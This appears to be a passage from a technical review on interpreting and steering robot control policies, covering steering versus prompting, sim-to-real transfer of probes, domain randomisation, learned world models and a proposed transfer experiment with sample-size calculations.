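Steering worked better than prompting in all four of Buurmeijer's comparisons, and for the blender, the prompt reduced the share of correct choices. Policies may respond poorly to unfamiliar instructions, as π0.5 did when it carried out a task it was told not to do. But the comparison is uneven, because the observer learned from 50 labelled attempts while a prompt uses none, and the researchers tried few wordings. In Hong's experiments, rewording the instruction was unlikely to remove noise from an image, so cleaning up the image before it reaches the policy would be a more natural alternative.

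A safety filter on the motor commands is hard to improve on when the rule concerns the movement itself. Buurmeijer and colleagues required a simulated arm to lift objects by at most 10 centimetres, or by at least 20. Their controller greatly increased compliance and kept task success high, but clipping the commands also worked well, with a 4-centimetre safety margin for the lower limit. A filter can guarantee a limit on each command, whereas the controller guarantees a limit only on the observer's reading. However, a filter that receives only commands cannot distinguish a banana from a fork, so the two methods could complement each other.

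Sampling up to 100 candidate movements at each decision and choosing one that met the limit worked much less well than steering. It gave less than 10% compliance and took nearly seven times as long to compute. Steering therefore produced movements that the unsteered policy rarely generates. In the trials on physical arms, however, steering mostly made existing behaviour more frequent. The unsteered policy already took the mug by its handle in one attempt in seven, and Häon's demonstrations included the slow and low movements that steering later produced.

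The methods differ greatly in how much they have been tested on physical robots. Mitra and colleagues' main comparison involved 1,200 attempts, including some with policies they had not finetuned, and Buurmeijer and colleagues made 600. Häon and colleagues ran ten episodes per variant, and Hong and colleagues worked only in simulation. Side effects on the task are less certain than the changes in behaviour. Häon and colleagues' main results on the UR5 cover height and speed but not task success. Buurmeijer and colleagues counted a physical trial as successful when the robot handled the chosen object, without checking whether it then filled the blender or loaded the oven.

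None of the studies that steer activations at run time compares steering with finetuning on the same data. One could make this comparison for the mug by finetuning π0.5 on the seven unsteered attempts that ended at the handle, then testing the finetuned and steered models with the mug in new positions. Finetuning might well be better for a preference that never changes. Steering has an advantage when the preference changes between tasks, because the user can switch steering off without loading another model.

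## From simulation to the physical robot

Researchers found most of the directions and features described so far in simulation, where they can read the true state and restart an episode exactly. A physical robot has real camera images, imperfect motors and objects whose weight nobody has typed into a file. Whether a finding "transfers" to such a robot is really four questions:

- Does a probe fitted in simulation read the right value from real camera images?
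- Does a direction found in simulation cause the same behaviour on the robot?
- Does the explanation predict when the robot will fail?
- Does the finding survive finetuning, or a move to a robot with a different body?

The answers can differ. Suppose real images shift a layer's activations by a constant vector $d$, perhaps because the lighting is duller than in the simulator. A probe then reads

$$w\cdot(h + d) + b = (w\cdot h + b) + w\cdot d,$$

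which is wrong by the same amount in every frame. If that amount is 6 centimetres and the object's position has a standard deviation of 5, the $R^2$ is $1 - 36/25 = -0.44$, even though the readings follow the object perfectly. Adding a steering vector still changes the reading by as much as it did in simulation, so steering may work where the probe appears to have failed. The reverse can also happen, when the probe is accurate but a stiff joint keeps the arm from making the steered movement.

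A constant shift is easy to correct because it takes only a few measured positions. *VLaRL* (2026), which adds a simulation-trained correction to a frozen VLA, warns more generally that simulated and real images can produce different distributions of activations even when the task is in a similar state.

### What changes on hardware

A probe needs labels, and on a physical robot someone has to measure them. *RobotKeyframing* (2024), for example, used a motion capture system to obtain a legged robot's position and orientation. Motion capture can also track a block on a table, but it doesn't measure the friction under the block or the force at the robot's fingertips. Extra sensors can measure some of this, although friction also changes with dust and wear.

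Sensor delays can make an accurate probe look inaccurate. *MoE-Loco* (2025) trained a walking policy with delays of 5 to 45 milliseconds in the robot's sensing of its own body. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 2.25 centimetres in 45 milliseconds. If the label is 45 milliseconds newer than the policy's input, a perfect probe of the hand's position will seem to be off by 2.25 centimetres, so researchers should align the labels and inputs in time before evaluating the probe.

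An intervention that changes a robot arm's path also changes the images the robot sees next. Its later activations then differ because of both the intervention and the new images. On a real table, a researcher can't rerun the episode exactly, because an object such as a mug never returns to quite the same place. She can compare the commands computed with and without the intervention from the first image, before the paths separate, or compare final outcomes over many trials.

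### Training across many simulated worlds

Engineers can't make a simulator match every floor and every motor, so they often train on many variations at once. This is called domain randomisation. For each training episode, the simulator draws physical parameters $\xi$, such as friction and motor strength, from chosen ranges, and training maximises the average reward,

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\big[R(\pi, \xi)\big].$$

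*MoE-Loco* varied the friction coefficient from 0 to 2 and motor strength by up to 10% in either direction, in the hope that the physical robot's values lie within these ranges.

A policy without memory must find one way of moving that works for every $\xi$, which tends to make it overcautious, whereas a policy with memory can detect that its feet are slipping and adjust. This memory is therefore a natural place to look for physical parameters, even if nobody trained the policy to record them.

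In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained policies to control a humanoid hand that turned a block or a Rubik's cube. Each policy had an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. During training, an automatic method widened the ranges of the physical parameters as the policy improved.

The researchers collected the memory's contents in new simulated environments and trained a small nonlinear probe to predict whether a parameter was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the probe was right half the time, no better than guessing. As the hand handled the cube, accuracy rose to over 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. OpenAI suggests that the policy stores what the task requires, since a larger cube hinders turning a face more than a heavier one does. A second probe predicted which of eight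 equal ranges contained the cube's size. Its uncertainty fell from three bits to about two, which is like narrowing eight equally likely ranges down to four. Most of this drop came within five seconds.

OpenAI also tested whether the policy uses its memory. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took the longest, and later flips were about 1.6 seconds faster. When the researchers erased the memory after the tenth flip, the next flip was slower again. On its website, OpenAI describes compressing the same kind of memory into six groups, and the most active group showed whether the hand was about to spin the cube or turn its top. Erasing the whole memory may therefore have slowed the next flip partly by removing the current plan.

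The paper reports probe accuracy and physical performance in separate places, but for the same four block-turning policies. Successes are the target positions reached in one trial, up to 50. The averages come from 500 simulated trials and 10 physical ones.

| Randomisation in training | Probe accuracy, cube size | Successes, simulation | Successes, physical hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, small | 68% | 21.0 | 1.4 |
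| Automatic, medium | 75% | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 79% | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 83% | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Ranges set by hand | not given | 42.5 | 2.7 |

The policies whose memory held more information about the cube did better on the physical hand, but they had also trained for longer, which could explain both trends. The policy with hand-set ranges would have been a better comparison, because it trained for as long as the "large" policy and scored about the same in simulation, but almost always failed early on the physical hand. If a probe had found little information about the cube's size in that policy's memory, the case for a link between memory and performance on the hand would be much stronger.

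OpenAI probed these policies only in simulation, where it found that they infer physical parameters. It showed separately that some of them work on a real hand. To test whether a policy also infers cube size on the real hand, OpenAI could have given the robot two real cubes of different sizes and applied the probe trained in simulation to the policy's memory.

### An estimate that training puts there

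Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, gave a walking robot an explicit estimate of its surroundings. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation. In the first phase of training, an encoder receives 17 true numbers from the simulator, including friction, payload and motor strength, and compresses them into a vector $z$ of eight numbers for the walking policy. In the second phase, a separate module learns to estimate that vector from the last half second of states $x$ and actions $a$:

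$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \mathcal L = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert^2 .$$

We should therefore expect $\hat z$ to contain information about friction, because the training target contains it. The estimate's behavior on a real floor is more interesting. The team covered the feet of a 12-kilogram robot in plastic and had it walk across an oily sheet, which it crossed in 90% of runs. In the one run they plotted, two of the estimate's eight numbers changed when the robot began to slip, and they stayed changed after its gait had recovered.

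This is early but weak evidence that an internal estimate learned in simulation responds to a physical event. It comes from one run and two of the eight numbers, without a measurement of the friction. The legs also pushed harder after the slip, so the numbers may have reflected that extra effort rather than the floor.

In the same paper, Kumar and colleagues also tested a version in simulation that estimated the physical parameters themselves. It succeeded in 56.5% of episodes, compared with 73.5% for RMA and 76.2% for a policy that received the true $z$. They point out that different parameters can have identical effects on what the robot senses. For example, a heavier load and weaker motors may both make the legs lag. The policy then doesn't need to tell them apart, so separate probes for load and motor strength could both do badly even if the network contains all the information it needs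 for walking.

*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds a phase to RMA in which the policy trains with the imperfect estimate, so that it learns to cope with the errors. A physical two-legged robot walked using the resulting policy. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports that RMA still becomes conservative when the ranges are wide. *SleepWalking* (2026) revisits OpenAI's question by examining which physical and terrain quantities can be recovered from a walking policy's representation of its history, again in simulation.

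### Reading a hidden property on a real bar

A robot lifting an uneven bar can't see where the centre of mass is, so it has to try a grasp, watch the bar tilt and try again. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) built a policy called SCOUT for such tasks and looked for a representation of the centre of mass inside it. This makes their study the closest to a test of whether a probe works on real input.

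SCOUT has a vector $q$, called the belief, which feeds both the policy and a model that predicts the outcome of each attempt. After a failure, the robot keeps all its weights fixed and adjusts only the belief, by gradient descent on the prediction error:

$$q_{j+1} = q_j - \eta\, \nabla_q\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert f(q_j, a_t, o_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f$ predicts an encoding of the outcome, $E$ encodes the real outcome, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and the action in attempt $t$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. If the bar tilts further left than predicted, the belief moves towards a value that would have predicted the tilt.

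In simulation, a nonlinear probe recovered the centre of mass from the belief with an $R^2$ of 0.982 when the robot picked up the bar and 0.965 when it pushed the bar. But Li and colleagues took each belief from the moment of a successful attempt, and an attempt succeeds when the robot acts close to the centre of mass, so a belief that encoded only where to grasp would score just as well. Probing the beliefs behind failed attempts, where the grasp and the centre of mass are in different places, would show which one the belief encodes.

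Their experiment with doors is more convincing because it includes an intervention. Four kinds of door look alike when closed but open differently. The researchers let SCOUT learn about one door, then copied its belief into the policy as it faced another door of the same kind but a different shape. With the copied belief, 91% of the policy's leading options matched the right way to open the door, compared with 89% for a belief learned on the second door itself and 26% with no learning. This result shows activation patching working between objects, though only in simulation.

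The team also decoded the belief while the robot adapted to the physical bar. This shows transfer only if the probe was trained in simulation and not refitted to real trials. A refitted probe would show that the information is present, but the real robot might encode it differently. The bar experiment also avoids much of the problem with camera images, because SCOUT receives point clouds (sets of 3D surface positions) and doesn't have to interpret colour or lighting.

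OpenAI's vision network for the block gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a probe might lose between simulated and real camera images. With the widest randomisation, the network's orientation error grew from 1.9 degrees on simulated images to 5.1 degrees on real ones, and its position error grew from 5.2 to 7.9 millimetres. OpenAI trained the network specifically to measure the block, on deliberately varied images, so a probe on a policy that never had to report a position may well lose more accuracy.

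### Causes, failures and new bodies

There is less evidence that a direction found in simulation causes the same behaviour on hardware. SCOUT, which was trained only in simulation, needed fewer attempts on the real bar than a policy without a belief. It averaged 2.2 attempts to pick the bar up and 2.9 to push it, while the other policy averaged 3.3 and 5.6, with 30 trials per method in each task. Updating the belief seems to help on hardware, but the comparison policy was a separately trained network, so the result doesn't isolate the belief's effect. A stricter test would copy the belief the policy forms with a left-heavy simulated bar into the policy facing a real bar, and measure whether the first grasp moves left.

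Steering trials on physical arms show that editing activations can change a real robot's behaviour, but none of them began with a direction fixed in simulation. Häon and colleagues chose their units from the weights of a model finetuned on real demonstrations, Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their mug observer to attempts by the physical arm, and Grant and colleagues injected activations recorded on the arm.

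Ahmed and colleagues' detectors did not clearly beat guessing at predicting failures on a physical arm. In OpenAI's paper, the researchers noticed that the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, or after struggling with one face for a while. They suggested that the memory had not yet picked up the cube's dynamics early in a trial, and that it had "forgotten" about flips after a long struggle with one face. They did not count these drops or read the memory before them. If the explanation is right, a probe's uncertainty about the cube should rise before a drop, and a researcher could write down that prediction in advance.

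Success in simulation cannot replace such a test. The policy with hand-set ranges scored slightly higher in simulation than the "large" policy but achieved a fifth as many successes on the physical hand. A finding that held on a robot last year may also need rechecking, even if the weights haven't changed. When OpenAI reran a policy from an earlier project, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0, presumably, according to the paper, because both the robot and the simulation had changed.

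When a policy's skills transfer to a new robot body, that does not show that its internal directions transferred too. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model trained in simulation succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a two-armed robot it had never trained on, while the base model succeeded in none. These trials measured behaviour, and finetuning might rearrange a policy's internal coordinates while improving its behaviour or leaving it unchanged.

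If finetuning changes a layer's activations from $h$ to $Ah$, with $A$ an invertible matrix, the old probe $w$ must be replaced by $A^{-\top}w$, and a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$. A researcher can estimate $A$ by running both networks on the same images, then test the original vector and the translated one. If only the translated vector works, the original explanation still holds after a change of coordinates. This comparison is harder with a new robot body, because the two policies may not accept the same images or produce the same kind of commands. Swann and colleagues found that finetuning on small datasets increases memorisation, which is a reason to expect losses that no change of coordinates can repair.

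### Studying a robot inside a learned world model

Physical trials are slow, so researchers may instead run the policy inside a learned world model, where they can repeat an episode as often as they like. According to *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, all such uses depend on the assumption that the same actions lead to the same distribution of events in the model as in the real world, and researchers rarely test this directly.

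In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly tested seven world models that generate video from robot actions. They recorded real robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They then gave each model the first image and the recorded actions, and had it generate the rest of the video. The main test episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts, about 40% of which fail.

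A model can show the arm moving correctly and still get the result wrong. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp. The researchers measured how closely the motion matched by comparing visual features in the real and generated frames, separately for the arm and the handled object. Over the first 30 seconds on an AgiBot G2 robot, Nano, the smaller version of Cosmos 3, scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm but 45.4 for the object. IRASim, another model, scored 78.8 and 29.1. All seven models did worse on objects than on arms or hands.

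The score of 45.4 combines distance with the confidence of the visual match, so it isn't the percentage of time that the object was in the right place. A small or deformable object may also be harder to match than a large arm. But a separate measure of outcomes shows the same weakness. A vision-language model checked statements such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper" at the end of each attempt. Cosmos 3 scored 53.1 over the first 30 seconds and 33.4 over complete episodes. GE-Sim 2.0, the best model on this robot, scored 72.5 and 60.3, and earlier training on a similar robot may have helped it.

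Even the lower scores may overstate the models' ability to predict outcomes. When Duan and colleagues replaced the correct final frame of an attempt with that of the previous attempt, the outcome score fell by 68% on average, not to zero. A score around 30 may therefore reflect little real prediction. The other checks were more reassuring, and people who compared pairs of videos agreed with the benchmark's measures in 88% to 93% of cases.

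Suppose a researcher steers a policy and the gripper closes two centimetres short of a piece of fruit. On the physical robot, the fruit would stay on the table. A world model that turns misses into grasps shows the fruit rising with the gripper, so she concludes that the steering was harmless. The error also affects the policy's activations, because the next image the policy receives shows the fruit in the gripper. A feature for "object grasped" becomes active, and she mistakenly records it as part of a successful episode.

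These models are therefore more useful for checking whether an edit moves the arm than for checking what the arm does to an object. Even for the arm, steering may produce movements that are rare in the world model's training data. *Beyond Domain Randomization* gives an example from walking, in which a learned dynamics model predicted stable steps for a policy that failed catastrophically in the simulator. *WorldOracle* also replays recorded actions, so it doesn't measure what happens when the policy reacts to a wrong image with a wrong command, which produces another wrong image. Reka designed its benchmark to test this closed loop by measuring how much of its real performance an agent keeps when it sees the model's predictions instead of the world.

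### A transfer experiment

One experiment could address all four questions. Suppose a VLA picks up a block, and a researcher working in simulation has found an activation direction that seems to encode the block's sideways position. She chooses a layer early enough that the policy still has to turn the position into a movement. She then freezes the probe, the steering vector, the layer, the steering strength and the time steps at which she will steer.

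Next, she runs thousands of simulated episodes to turn the push into a physical prediction, such as "the gripper will close 3 centimetres further right". She records this prediction, with a tolerance of 1 centimetre, before she switches on the robot. The simulated pushes must follow the same schedule as the physical ones, because a policy that observes the block again after each action chunk may correct some of the error.

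On the physical arm, she places the block at measured positions and reads the frozen probe. She reports the average offset, the remaining error in centimetres and the correlation, so that a constant shift from the real images doesn't hide a good reading. At each position she then runs four kinds of trial in random order:

- no push
- the frozen direction
- a random direction of the same length, newly drawn each time
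- the direction for a different object on the table

The result is how far to the right of the block the gripper closes. She should log the commands as well as the movement. If the commands shift by 3 centimetres but the hand moves by only 1, the direction has changed the network's output as intended, and the shortfall comes from the motors.

The number of trials depends on how much the closing position varies by itself. Assume a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3 centimetres, which a short pilot would have to confirm. To detect a difference of $\delta$ between two conditions with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, she needs

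$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

trials in each. For $\delta = 3$ this gives 21. But detecting some shift is a weak test of a prediction that names its size. To measure the shift to within $m = 1$ centimetre, with 95% confidence, she needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96)^2\,\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{m^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between trials that start from the same position. Matching the positions pays off if some of them are consistently harder for the arm.

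| Goal | Trials per condition |
|---|---|
| Detect a shift of 3 cm | 21 |
| Measure the shift to within 1 cm, unmatched positions | 70 |
| Measure the shift to within 1 cm, matched positions with $\rho = 0.5$ | 35 |
| Detect a rise in success from 50% to 70% | 121 |

With matched positions, the four conditions take 140 trials, or less than five hours at two minutes each. The last row shows why she should measure centimetres instead of counting successes. Typical robot studies are far smaller. *DyGRO-VLA* (2026) used 20 physical trials per task, so a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Kumar and colleagues ran five trials per method in their indoor tests, and stopped after two when a method failed badly, to protect the robot. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

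The trials without a push can also test whether the explanation predicts failures. If the policy relies on the position the probe reads, a reading 4 centimetres too far left should mean that the gripper goes about 4 centimetres too far left. The researcher can compute the expected gripper error from the first image and save the prediction before the arm moves. At a failure rate of 20%, 35 trials would contain only about seven failures, so she should add trials with unfamiliar lighting or block positions to provoke more.

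She then finetunes the policy on a different task and repeats the measurements, first with the original vectors and then with the translated ones. Finally, she tests a second arm, using its own simulator to make a new prediction, because the same push may move a longer arm's gripper a different distance.
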